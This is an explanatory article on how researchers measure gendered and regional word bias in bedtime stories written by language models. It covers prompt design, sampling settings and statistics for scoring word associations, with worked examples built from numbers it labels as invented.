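# Word bias in fiction written by language models: how gendered vocabulary and regional stereotypes are measured and told apart from genre conventions

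## Word patterns in generated stories and how they came to be studied

Surface-level word bias is the tendency of certain words to appear more often in a language model's stories for or about one group than in its stories for or about another. Researchers measure it by counting words, without interpreting the plot. The name comes from research on bedtime stories. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with two requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A Persian father asks for a story for his daughter, and the model returns "The Moon and the Little Star". The same request for a son produces "The Brave Little Sparrow". The researchers interpret the girl's title as depicting someone small and shiny, and the boy's as emphasizing boldness. Both titles contain "little", though, so the contrast comes from "brave" and from the choice of a star for the girl and a bird for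 the boy.

A pair like this raises the questions of how strongly the child's gender is associated with the words and whether that association is objectionable. Counting words across more stories can answer the first question. The answer to the second also depends on what bedtime stories normally contain and on what people believe about girls and boys, or about Iranians and Germans.

### How a model picks up word associations

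A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that this word comes next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) Software then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this several hundred times produces a bedtime story. A parent's request for the story is part of the text, so the word "daughter" in that request can still affect the probabilities in the last sentence.

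The model's probabilities come from training, in which developers run it over an enormous quantity of writing and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the words that come next. If that writing mentions flowers near girls more often than near boys, giving "flower" a slightly higher probability after "daughter" improves the predictions, so the model learns to do this without anyone writing a rule. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, showed that a standard statistical model of ordinary web text contains a range of biases that psychologists know from the Implicit Association Test. That test times how quickly people pair one idea with another.

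In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) measured next-word probabilities directly. They gave four small open models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and compared the probability that the next word would be "She" or a similar word with the probability of "He" or its equivalents. Relative to a neutral sentence about someone walking down the street, the probabilities shifted towards the stereotyped gender in every model. On average, the shift was 81% as large as when the person went in and shopped. Walking past a shop reveals almost nothing about a person, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of a word in the text can steer what follows. They did not test the opposite direction, as in a request for a bedtime story, where the model starts with the child and chooses the objects around her. The same patterns in the training text would plausibly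 produce both effects.

Some evidence on regional words comes from the training text itself. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text anyone can search, complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures was probably eating or wearing. They then searched the training text for documents in which the dish or garment appeared near the name of the culture and other cultures did not dominate. If this link was far stronger for one culture than for the rest, they classed the item as memorised, as with the kimono and Japan. Memorised items made up 46% of the food and 26% of the clothing. Much of the remainder was generic ("t-shirt" appeared for over half of the cultures) or borrowed from another culture, as when the model dressed a Korean neighbour in a kimono. For some cultures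 that the training text seldom mentions, the model produced no memorised items.

This evidence comes from co-occurrence in one fairly small model, and Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without the documents. Outsiders cannot even search GPT-4o's training text. Chat models also go through later rounds of training on what counts as a good answer, which may strengthen or weaken an association. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) compared stories for daughters and sons from 16 models, and they acknowledge that such comparisons cannot separate the effect of the training text from that of the later stages.

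### Why one story proves nothing

Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same request usually gives a different story each time. In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) took single sentences from contemporary novels and had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, continue each one five times. Given a sentence from a book by Mahasweta Devi about a character called Douloti, GPT-3 referred to Douloti as "he" in one continuation and "she" in another. Two stories are too few to show whether GPT-3 tended to make the character male or female.

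Lucy and Bamman therefore gathered 7,334 paired stories with the same opening sentence and a main character whom the model had happened to make masculine in one story and feminine in the other. Across the whole set, family and appearance came up more with feminine characters, and politics and war more with masculine ones. The little star and the brave sparrow, like Douloti, are single examples, and the daughter might get the sparrow if the model were asked again.

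The smaller a difference is, the more stories researchers need to measure it. Muthukumarana and colleagues generated their full set of stories five times with each model, aiming each time for 420 stories for daughters and 420 for sons, spread over 35 countries and 12 storytellers. They counted words of agency (initiative, achievement) and words of communion (warmth, care for others). With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of 2025, the stories for sons had fewer communion words in all five rounds, by roughly 4 to 9%. The difference in agency words was small and changed direction between rounds, from about 2% fewer for sons in one to 3% more in another. A team that ran only one round could have published either result, based on some 800 stories. Across all the models, with more than 62,000 stories, the margin of error on the agency difference is less than one percentage point either way.

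### Word bias, stereotype and genre convention

The condition is the detail that researchers vary between sets of stories, such as "daughter" or "son". If "garden" occurs in 40 of every 100 stories for daughters and 25 of every 100 for sons, in a sample large enough to rule out chance, the difference is a surface-level word bias. The term describes only how often the word appears, regardless of whether the heroine plants the garden or owns it.

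A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group that someone applies to its members regardless of the individual case. Suppose a parent asks a language model for a story about "my daughter" and says nothing else about her. If the model makes the heroine gentle and fond of flowers because girls are supposed to be that way, the story follows a stereotype. A genre convention is an element that writers and readers expect in a kind of story, such as the forest in a European fairy tale. Readers don't take the forest as information about where European children live.

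The same word can count as gendered vocabulary, a regional stereotype and a genre convention. In *Biased Tales*, "dragon" is associated with boys and also with Asian families. Dragons are stock figures in fairy tales, which explains why a bedtime story has one but not why sons get more of them than daughters. Nationality is less clear, because a country's name may call up a different storytelling tradition with its own stock figures. Convention could then account for some or all of the difference.

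This is why the strength of an association and the objection to it need separate treatment. Muthukumarana and colleagues similarly distinguish between differences in stories for girls and boys, differences that match a known stereotype, and stories that narrow what a child sees as open to her. They say their word counts are relevant only to the first two. Evidence of narrowing would have to come from how the words function in the narrative.

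### The design of *Biased Tales*

Rooein and colleagues, at Bocconi University and ETH Zurich, built their collection of stories from the prompt "I am a [parent]. Write a bedtime story for my [child]." The parent could be a mother, a father or simply a parent, and the child a daughter, a son or simply a child, which makes nine combinations. The researchers added at most one other detail about the parent, either a nationality, an ethnicity or a religion. They sent every prompt five times to each of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B from Meta, and Mixtral from the French company Mistral. They left the temperature, which controls randomness, at 1, so each model chose words according to its own unadjusted probabilities.

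| Detail added about the parent | Possible values | Prompts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 | 135 |
| Nationality | 28 | 252 | 3,780 |
| Ethnicity | 6 | 54 | 810 |
| Religion | 6 | 54 | 810 |
| Total | | 369 | 5,535 |

The collection holds 5,531 stories, all in English, after excluding four that came back in German, Russian or Portuguese. Over two thirds of them come from prompts with a nationality, but each nationality has only about 135 stories, 45 from each model. Prompts that mention a daughter and no background produced only 45 stories, so the totals for girls and boys come mostly from stories that also carry a national, ethnic or religious label. The models are also old by now, since the collection began in September 2024 (the end date given in the paper, January 2024, is surely a slip for 2025).

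In a manual check of 100 stories, 91% referred to the requested background in their opening lines. The others mostly drifted towards a British or American setting, whatever the prompt requested.

Rooein and colleagues also studied how the stories portray their protagonists and where they take place. Two annotators with experience in computational linguistics read 1,000 randomly chosen stories and listed each protagonist's attributes. GPT-4o labelled the rest. The researchers sorted the 2,536 different attributes into physical, emotional, mental and moral groups, with a fifth group for unusual ones such as a spark within the heart. The setting labels cover the landscape (desert, mountain, water, greenery or a magical place), the type of settlement (city, town or village) and the family's wealth (poor, middle-class or wealthy). Each could also be labelled "none".

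To check the attribute labels, the researchers converted each list into a vector, a row of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. On a scale where 100 means identical, the two annotators' lists scored 84.52 against each other, and the human lists scored 75.49 against GPT-4o's. This test is lenient, because two lists of compliments to a fairy-tale hero will score as fairly similar even if they share no words. GPT-4o had also written about a third of the stories, so it was partly labelling its own output. The findings about heroes and settings depend on these labels, but the word counts use the full text and are unaffected.

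The main result of the word counts is that "flower" and "love" are associated with girls, and "desert" with African and Middle Eastern families. Two other studies used larger collections. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, generated 349,920 children's stories in eight languages, from Arabic to Swahili, with three open models, and combined nationality, religion and social class in a single prompt. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked the smaller gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, and found that the stories included national symbols but nearly always had the same plot. Word counts can therefore mislead, because two sets of stories can differ a good deal in vocabulary but hardly at all in what happens.

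The main text of *Biased Tales* has no human baseline, meaning the same measurement made on stories of the same genre written by people. It therefore leaves open whether the models exaggerate what children's authors already do. Lucy and Bamman compared GPT-3's stories with novel excerpts that began with the same sentences.

Melanie Walsh, an assistant professor at the University of Washington, counted how 300 popular children's books gender their animals (University of Washington, 2026). Frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time, while cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. When Walsh and journalists from The Pudding had 1,300 people continue stories about talking animals, every animal was more likely to be male. A model that made 90% of its wolves male would therefore be no more skewed than these children's books. There is no comparable figure from human writing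 for the flowers and deserts in *Biased Tales*.

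## Writing prompts that allow a fair comparison

The flowers and deserts in *Biased Tales* came from one form of request, and another form might have produced other words. In a fair comparison, the prompts differ only in the condition being tested, and anything else that could affect the stories is the same, or varies equally, across conditions.

### Whose identity changes

A prompt for a bedtime story can give a nationality or a gender to the parent, the child or the hero. Rooein and colleagues specified the parent's nationality, as in "I am an Egyptian father", and the child's gender. Their prompts did not specify the hero or the setting, so a model could have answered the Egyptian father with a story about a hedgehog in Norway. A desert setting therefore rests on two assumptions, that an Egyptian family wants a story set somewhere like Egypt and that Egypt means desert, although most Egyptians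 live along the Nile. If the father had asked for a story set in the Sahara, "desert" would only describe the place he chose. Rooein and colleagues write of stories "set in" Africa and the Middle East, but those settings were part of the models' output.

The same problem arises with gender. "For my daughter" identifies the listener, and Muthukumarana and colleagues point out that the protagonist may have a different gender. A flower in the story could reflect an assumption about what girls like to hear or about what heroines do. To study heroines separately, a researcher can ask for "a story about a girl" without mentioning the listener.

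Researchers can also assign the identity to the model. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) told six models to write short pieces, such as lesson plans and letters, as a male or female professional in India with a given occupation and personality. This design suits role-playing applications, whereas the parent's request is closer to how a family would use a chatbot and reveals assumptions the model makes unprompted.

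### Stating the group, hinting at it or leaving it open

An explicit label such as "daughter" or "Egyptian" makes clear which group a story belongs to, but also draws attention to it. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested how much this matters with short prompts about people who had, for example, a moustache or long hair. One version asked for the word that comes to mind, and another for the "gendered pronoun". They measured the change in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). In most of the six open models, mentioning gender moved the probabilities by around 0.6. Prompts that resembled a bias test generally produced more "they" and less "he".

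These were not stories, and "my daughter" is an ordinary phrase for a parent to use. The result is still a reason to avoid wording like "a story with a female protagonist", which sounds more like a test than a parent's request for a bedtime story.

A name can hint at the group instead, and some researchers compare characters with Arab and Western names. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which names led to less stereotyped output. But a name can suggest gender, region, religion, class and age all at once, so if stories about Fatima differ from stories about Emma, the researcher can't tell which of these made the difference. A single name may also have its own associations, perhaps with a famous person. Using a dozen names for each group reduces the effect of those associations, but the researcher still can't tell which trait made the difference.

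Researchers can measure a model's default by leaving a character's gender or region unstated in the prompt. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story about a talking animal of unstated gender and recorded the pronouns they used. This shows which gender a model picks, but not how it portrays a girl or a boy when the prompt specifies one.

### What a neutral child adds

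Suppose again that "garden" occurs in 40 of every 100 stories for daughters and 25 of every 100 for sons. If it occurs in 38 of every 100 stories for "my child", the difference comes mostly from the word being less common in stories for sons. If it occurs in 26, the difference comes mostly from the word being more common in stories for daughters. Comparing only daughters and sons gives a difference of 15 stories per 100 in both cases. Muthukumarana and colleagues did not include a gender-neutral prompt, so they can say that stories for sons contain more words of agency than stories for daughters, but not which of the two departs from the model's usual story.

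Rooein and colleagues included neutral prompts that said "child" instead of "daughter" or "son", and the stories from these prompts were more likely to contain animal words. In GPT-4o's stories, "squirrel" had a correlation of 0.12 with the neutral prompts and "owl" one of 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among the words that described the protagonist, "fur" had a correlation of 0.13. For daughters, the strongest word in GPT-4o's stories was "princess", at 0.27. The correlations with "child" are weak, but they suggest that naming the child's gender makes a human hero somewhat more likely. A comparison limited to daughters and sons would miss this, because both prompts name a gender.

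The neutral condition can lead to a different kind of story, so it is not a midpoint between girl and boy. Researchers should check what proportion of its heroes are animals before using it as a baseline.

The baseline also has to cover the other factors in the study. Kumar and colleagues combined male and female writers with 18 personality descriptions but used the neutral writer only in prompts without a personality description, so their design can't show how a manipulative teacher of unstated gender would come across.

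### Crossing the details

A model that reads "Iraqi" may assume that the family is Muslim. Because no prompt in *Biased Tales* combined a nationality with a religion, the design can't separate words that come from the country from words that come from the assumed religion. A crossed design, which uses every combination of the factors, can. Ouyang and colleagues built *BIASEDTALES-ML* this way, and the number of stories grows quickly:

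| Factor | Values | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 27 | 27 |
| Religion | 6 | 162 |
| Social class | 2 | 324 |
| Parent's role | 3 | 972 |
| Child's gender (including neutral) | 3 | 2,916 |
| Language | 8 | 23,328 |
| Model | 3 | 69,984 |
| Repeats | 5 | 349,920 |

The 2,916 prompts exist in each of the eight languages, and native speakers adapted the wording. Each asks for a story of 300 to 500 words for a six-year-old. The template in the paper also has a sentence about ethnic descent, but the models probably never received it, since it is missing from the sample prompts and not reflected in the prompt count. The plan includes 1,620 English stories per nationality, compared with about 135 in *Biased Tales*, because each story counts toward the results for nationality, religion, class, role and gender at once.

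Crossing factors can also show whether one changes the effect of another. Muthukumarana and colleagues crossed the child's gender with the storyteller's. Sociability words were about 11% less frequent in stories for sons than in stories for daughters when the storyteller was female, and 18% less frequent when the storyteller was male. A study with only mothers as storytellers would have underestimated the difference for fathers.

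Giving every combination of traits equal weight produces a set of families unlike any real population. In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, one sixth of the Saudi families are atheist and another sixth Hindu, so the average "Saudi" story doesn't represent what Saudi parents would receive. Few parents would state their nationality, class and religion in one request. Researchers who want to estimate what actual users see can weight the combinations by how common they are. Equal weights are better for isolating the effect of a single word in the prompt.

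### Temperature, repeats and echoed words

A model gives each possible next word a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely. Low temperatures therefore make likely words even more likely, which can exaggerate a difference between groups or hide one among rarer words.

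Muthukumarana and colleagues used a temperature of 0.85. Ouyang and colleagues used 1 but also limited each choice to the 50 most likely tokens, so the two studies' word frequencies are not strictly comparable, even for the same model. Finkley and colleagues varied the temperature, mostly between 0.75 and 1.25, and found little change in the pronouns, but vocabulary as a whole has far more room to vary. Some models also restrict the temperature. The maximum for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is 1. The temperature has to be the same for both conditions.

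The number of repeats depends on what the researcher wants to describe. Finkley and colleagues ran each combination of animal, setting and temperature 50 times per model, enough to say something about a single combination. Ouyang and colleagues needed only five repeats, because their results for girls average over hundreds of different prompts. For a general statement about girls and boys on a fixed budget, new prompts are usually more useful than further repeats, because they reduce chance variation as repeats do and also show whether the result holds in other circumstances.

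Words that merely repeat the prompt have to be removed from the count. A story for a son tends to contain the word "son", which isn't evidence of how the model portrays boys. Rooein and colleagues removed "child", "daughter" and "son", but left in "father" and "mother". As a result, "father" is the word most correlated with the fathers' stories, at 0.35, while the next word, "tale", reaches only 0.06. Apart from "father", hardly any word distinguishes these stories, which fits their conclusion that the parent's role had no distinct effect.

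Other words are harder to classify. "Allah" has a correlation of 0.86 with Muslim families, and the word mostly restates the religion even though it doesn't appear in the prompt. The model itself supplies names such as Ling, which goes with Asian families, so these may be of interest in themselves. It is sensible to remove literal echoes of the prompt from the stories in every condition, and to report names and religious terms separately.

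### Starting from the trait instead of the child

An experiment can also run in the opposite direction, from traits to gender. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) gave models a trait such as "caring" or "reckless" and recorded which gender appeared in the story. They used 28 attributes, made up of 25 traits and three kinds of ending. They labelled 12 as male, 12 as female and four as neither, based on psychological research on stereotypes. Each prompt included zero, one, two or six attributes and asked for one or two paragraphs in words that a three-year-old would understand. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 produced 148,082 usable stories.

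To measure gender, Masoudian and colleagues counted names and other gendered words from a list of 14,255. They subtracted the female share from the male share, so 0 means balance and 1 means all the gendered words are male. When the prompt named no trait, GPT-4o had a gap of 0.43, so about 72% of the gendered words in an average story were male. The gap was between 0.39 and 0.47 for three of the other models and slightly below zero for the smallest model, which also wrote the worst stories.

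This baseline is essential because the share of boys who are brave is a different measure from the share of brave heroes who are boys. Suppose a model writes 100 stories, 72 about boys and 28 about girls, and makes half of the boys and half of the girls brave. It treats bravery identically for both, yet 36 of the 50 brave heroes, or 72%, are boys. A trait leans male only if the share of boys is higher in stories with that trait than in the model's stories overall.

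With a single trait in the prompt, the gap in the four larger models fell to between 0.15 and 0.28. Masoudian and colleagues conclude that traits reduce the bias towards males. However, the prompts with traits also said that the story should be about humans, while the prompts without traits did not. Without that instruction, a story for a small child may well be about animals, which people tend to make male. The drop could therefore come from the instruction to write about humans, the traits, or both.

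Comparing male with female traits avoids this flaw because both sets of prompts mention humans. In the four larger models, the gap was 0.18 to 0.37 higher with male traits than with female ones. Two traits of the same gender had a stronger effect than one, and a male and a female trait roughly cancelled each other out. Positive traits made stories more female, even when they were stereotypically male, such as leadership.

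The stories moved in the direction that the psychological labels predict 60.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. GPT-4o reached 64.7%, but its rate varied widely by trait, from 95% for "reckless" to only 31% for "assertiveness", which usually moved its stories towards females. These rates call for some caution because they count movement away from the no-trait baseline, and the baseline figures aren't quite consistent. For the largest DeepSeek model, the reported shifts imply an average gap of about 0.35 with one trait, but the paper gives 0.15.

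The method also counts every gendered word in the story, including words for characters who don't have the trait. A story about a reckless girl who frightens her father and two brothers could therefore count as mostly male, a limitation that Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the stories go wrong

Good prompts can still produce unusable stories. Ouyang and colleagues ran a language-identification program on every story and kept only those it identified as being in the requested language with more than 50% confidence. At least 95% of stories passed in seven of the languages, but only 49.3% passed in Swahili. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest Swahili pass rate, at 31.3%, compared with 58.6% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. These figures contradict Ouyang and colleagues' claim that the 8B models maintained their quality across languages. Llama-3.1-8B has an average of 1.6 remaining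 stories for each of the 2,916 Swahili prompts, instead of five. The program checks only the language, so some of the remaining stories may also be poor.

Muthukumarana and colleagues lost 4,327 of their 67,200 stories to refusals, failures and near-empty answers. Losses on this scale can distort a comparison if they affect one group more than another. For instance, Swahili stories about American families might be rejected more often than those about Kenyan families because the model switches to English. For their main comparison, Muthukumarana and colleagues used a combination of model, country and storyteller only if it had at least one valid story for a daughter and one for a son. When a story was the wrong length, they told the model to correct it and allowed up to three more attempts. Kumar and colleagues had people identify malformed texts, then generated replacements. Retries and replacements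 fill gaps, but they also affect which stories enter the sample, so the results should include the number of rejections in each condition.

A story can be in perfect English and still ignore the condition in its prompt. One DeepSeek story that Masoudian and colleagues print was supposed to be about neglect, but it describes a girl called Lily carefully picking flowers and giving them to a friend. Some stories in *Biased Tales* similarly drifted towards a British or American setting. Such stories are worth keeping because the drift shows the model's default. Including them makes the measured differences between countries smaller, but closer to those in the stories parents would receive.

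### Testing more than one wording

The wording of a prompt can affect the result even when every story uses the same wording. Muthukumarana and colleagues included the sentence "our family descends from a rich culture" in their prompts, referring to the given country. The sentence appeared in prompts for both daughters and sons, so it doesn't favour either, but it encourages the models to mention festivals and ancestors in every story, which would inflate a count of traditional words. In the animal stories of Finkley and colleagues, 31.6% of characters were masculine when the animal went to a river and 45.8% when it went to a store. They regard the effect of the setting as minor, but a study that used only the river would have reported a noticeably different level of bias from one that used only the store. Gao and Kreiss made small changes to the prompts of earlier bias studies and found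 that the patterns often shifted or even reversed.

Some of the variation between differently worded prompts is chance. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias questions, separates chance from the effect of wording by comparing three equivalent wordings with three runs of the same wording. The models' choices changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and in 6.3% with identical ones, so wording added about four percentage points. Wording can also affect whether a model answers at all. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was asked to rate places, identified by their coordinates, for intelligence. It refused 10% of the time with the original wording and 61% when the rating scale was reversed.

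*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) describes a systematic way to vary a prompt. The researchers wrote three versions each of the opening, the instructions and the closing, and arranged the parts in two orders, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 versions of each prompt. They wrote the paraphrases themselves because a language model might have introduced its own biases. In the statistical test, they grouped the answers by original prompt, because answers to different versions of the same question are not independent evidence.

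Applying all 54 versions to *BIASEDTALES-ML* would require almost 19 million stories. A researcher could instead replace the five repeats of each prompt with one story from each of five wordings, using the same five wordings for daughters, sons and children. This keeps the total at 349,920 stories and lets the researcher check whether a word such as "flower" is more common in the daughter stories under all five wordings.

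## Scoring how strongly a word goes with a group

A researcher has to decide what counts as an occurrence of "flower" and how to score the difference in its use between two groups. Both decisions affect which words rank highest. Common scores can rank the same words in very different orders, mostly because they treat rare words and small groups differently.

### Preparing the text

A computer treats "flower", "flowers" and "Flower" as three different words unless someone merges them. *Tecnologica cosa* (2021) scored how closely words go with each narrator in Boccaccio's *Decameron*. For Panfilo, "figliuol" scored high and "figliuolo" scored low, although both mean "son". The usual remedies are lemmatisation, which replaces each form with its dictionary entry, and stemming, which cuts off endings by rule, so that "baby" and "babies" both become "babi". Rooein and colleagues seem to have merged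 the forms of nouns but not verbs, since their lists contain "leaf" and "tree" in the singular but have separate entries for "love" and "loved".

Researchers should remove names before converting the text to lower case. Otherwise the name Lily, which is common for heroines in these stories, looks the same as the flower. Published word lists also tend to be short, so each name takes the place of an ordinary word.

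Software that finds names automatically can introduce its own bias. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on this task with Arabic sentences, and most of them recognised Western names better than Arab ones. The gap in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, was around 5 points for people's names and up to 20 for places. A program with this weakness would remove Emma and Berlin but leave in some Arab names, which would then appear among the top words for Middle Eastern families as if they were ordinary vocabulary. The top hundred words for each group are therefore worth checking by hand.

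The next choice is between counting the stories that contain a word and counting every use of it. A story whose heroine is a talking flower might use "flower" 30 times, and in a count of uses it would weigh as much as 30 stories that each use the word once. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), which compared human texts with versions edited by ChatGPT, counted documents because the aim was to measure how widely a word is used, not how often. Rooein and colleagues also recorded only whether a story contains a word.

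Counting stories has weaknesses too. Longer stories contain more different words, so if the stories for daughters are longer, almost every word will seem to be associated with daughters. Researchers can check for this by comparing average lengths, or avoid it by using only the first 300 words of each story. The method also misses differences in how often very common words are used. If nearly every bedtime story contains "night", counting stories can't show that one group's stories use it twice as often.

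### Correlation

The numbers in this table are invented, but they produce about the same correlation that Rooein and colleagues published for "flower" and daughters. The "other" stories are for sons and for children of unstated gender.

| Invented example | With "flower" | Without "flower" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories for daughters | a = 400 | b = 600 | 1,000 |
| Other stories | c = 510 | d = 1,490 | 2,000 |

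To calculate the correlation, the researcher gives each story a 1 if it contains "flower" and a 0 if it doesn't, and a second 1 or 0 for whether it is for a daughter. The Pearson correlation between the two columns, which statisticians call the phi coefficient when both are yes-or-no facts, is:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here the score is 290,000 divided by about 1,950,000, or 0.15. A score of 1 would mean every story for daughters contains the word and no other story does. A score of 0 means the word is equally common in both groups, and a negative score means it is less common in stories for daughters.

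Rooein and colleagues print this figure as "15%", which a reader could easily mistake for a share of stories. In the invented table, "flower" appears in 40% of the daughter stories and 25.5% of the others, so most daughter stories don't contain the word. The word doesn't reliably identify a daughter story either, because only 400 of the 910 stories that contain it (44%) are for daughters.

Different percentages can also produce the same correlation. A word found in 10% of daughter stories and 3% of the others would have a correlation of 0.15 too. That word is more than three times as common in daughter stories, but 90% of them don't contain it.

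A less obvious problem is that the correlation depends on the size of the group. An equivalent way to write the formula makes this visible:

φ = (difference between the two rates) × √[g(1 − g) / p(1 − p)]

In this version, g is the share of all stories that belong to the group, and p is the share that contain the word. With daughters making up a third of the stories, the square root is about 1.03, so the correlation is close to the difference of 14.5 percentage points. If "flower" appeared at the same rates for nationality, in 40% of the stories for one nationality out of 28 and 25.5% of the rest, the square root would be 0.42 and the correlation only 0.06. If the group were one of six equally large ones, as with ethnicity in *Biased Tales*, the correlation would be 0.12.

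The effect is large enough to hide very strong associations. A word that appeared in every story for one of the 28 nationalities, and in 25.5% of the rest, would have a correlation of just 0.31.

For this reason, a reader of *Biased Tales* can't compare the sizes of the correlations for gender and nationality. For their main list, Rooein and colleagues combined the 28 nationalities into six regions, which are larger groups but still unequal. The Asian group has far more countries than the North American one, so even two regional correlations of the same size can reflect different gaps in the stories.

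### Odds ratios and log-odds

The odds of a word are the number of stories with it divided by the number without it. For "flower" they are 400/600, or 0.67, in stories for daughters and 510/1,490, or 0.34, in the others. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

OR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc = 1.95

The odds ratio doesn't change if one group has more stories than the other, provided the rates stay the same, so it would be 1.95 for the single nationality too. But people tend to misread 1.95 as "nearly twice as often", when 40% is only 1.57 times 25.5%. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of the rates grows as a word becomes more common.

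The odds ratio and the ratio of frequencies are almost equal when researchers count uses of a word instead of stories containing it, because any one word makes up a tiny part of the text. Naous and colleagues, who compared stories about characters with Arab and Western names, did this with adjectives, dividing the count of each adjective by the count of all the others. An odds ratio of 2 in their results means that the adjective is about twice as frequent in one group of stories as in the other. The same odds ratio from a table of stories can mean a considerably smaller difference.

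Most researchers take the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which makes it symmetrical. A word with an odds ratio of 1.95 for daughters has one of 0.51 for the other group, but the logarithms are 0.67 and −0.67. The logarithm also has a simple standard error, a measure of how far chance alone is likely to move it:

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = 0.08

The 95% interval for the log-odds ratio extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.51 to 0.83, or from 1.66 to 2.29 as an odds ratio. The z-score is the log-odds ratio divided by its standard error, and for "flower" it is 8.1. If the word were equally common in both groups, the z-score would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time.

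The z-score combines the strength of an association with the amount of evidence for it. With 100,000 stories in each group, a word that appears in 40% of one group's stories and 39% of the other's would have a z-score of 4.6, even though the difference is too small for a parent to notice.

### Rare words and the informative prior

Suppose "teapot" appears in three of the 1,000 daughter stories and none of the others. Its odds ratio is infinite, so it would rank above "flower" in any list sorted by odds ratio. But if a word appears in exactly three of the 3,000 stories, the probability that all three are daughter stories by chance is about one in 27. Among 2,700 such words, around 100 would appear only in daughter stories by chance.

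Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, examined this problem with speeches on abortion in the US Senate from 1999 and 2000. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, which makes sense, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high. Sorting by the log-odds ratio filled the lists with similar oddities, such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". Sorting by the difference between the parties' rates of use filled them with words like "the" and "to", because chance produces the largest differences in rate among the most common words.

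Monroe and colleagues also criticise two popular fixes. One is to delete common function words, but the standard lists of these words include "her", which matters in a debate on abortion and would matter just as much in stories about girls. Deleting them also moves up the next most common words, such as "Senate" in the Senate data. The other fix is to set a minimum frequency, which tends to produce a list of words that only just reach it. Their example is a published ranking of baby names by the mother's education, which required at least ten uses of a name and had Lucienne and Dov at the top. They suspect that both names had barely more than ten uses.

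Their own remedy starts with the z-score, which already moves most of the rare words down because their standard errors are large. They then add an informative Dirichlet prior, which amounts to mixing some imaginary text into both groups before comparing them. The imaginary text contains each word in its usual proportion, taken from a larger background collection. The log-odds score becomes:

δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

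z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the number of times each group's texts use the word, and n₁ and n₂ are the total number of words in those texts. The prior adds α₀ imaginary words to each group, of which α are the word in question. Adding more imaginary words moves both groups closer to the background rate, so it takes stronger real evidence to separate them. In the Senate data, the prior replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the top 20 Republican words with words such as "infant" and "brutal".

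The formula is written for counts of word uses, but it also works for counts of stories. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025) describes a version that divides the imaginary cases into "present" and "absent" according to the word's background share. For the invented table, a prior of 100 stories would add about 30 with "flower" and 70 without it to each group. The standard error then needs all four terms, as in the previous formula. The two-term version assumes that the word is a tiny part of the text, and would give a standard error of 0.07 instead of 0.08 for the original "flower" table.

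The results below also include normalised mutual information, which the next part explains.

| Invented example | "flower" (400 of 1,000 against 510 of 2,000) | "teapot" (3 of 1,000 against 0 of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Odds ratio | 1.95 | infinite |
| Log-odds ratio, no prior | 0.67 | infinite |
| Log-odds ratio, prior of 100 stories | 0.62 | 4.08 |
| z-score, prior of 100 stories | 7.8 | 1.3 |
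| Normalised mutual information | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Even with the prior, "teapot" has a much larger log-odds ratio than "flower". Only the z-score and the correlation sensibly rank "flower" above "teapot".

Researchers choose the background text in different ways. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of automated feedback on student essays, pooled the word counts of the two sets it was comparing. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) used 10,000 prompts that people had written to chatbots. Chatbot prompts would be a poor choice for bedtime stories because they presumably contain a lot of computer code and few mentions of dragons. The prior would then add almost no imaginary occurrences of "dragon" and do little to restrain that word's score. A large pool of bedtime stories from all conditions is a better match.

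The size of the prior also affects the scores. If the researcher added the whole pooled table to each group (910 stories with "flower" and 2,090 without), the log-odds ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.21 and the z-score from 8.1 to 4.5, even though the stories were the same. A paper that reports log-odds scores should give the background text and the value of α₀, and readers shouldn't compare scores from studies with different priors.

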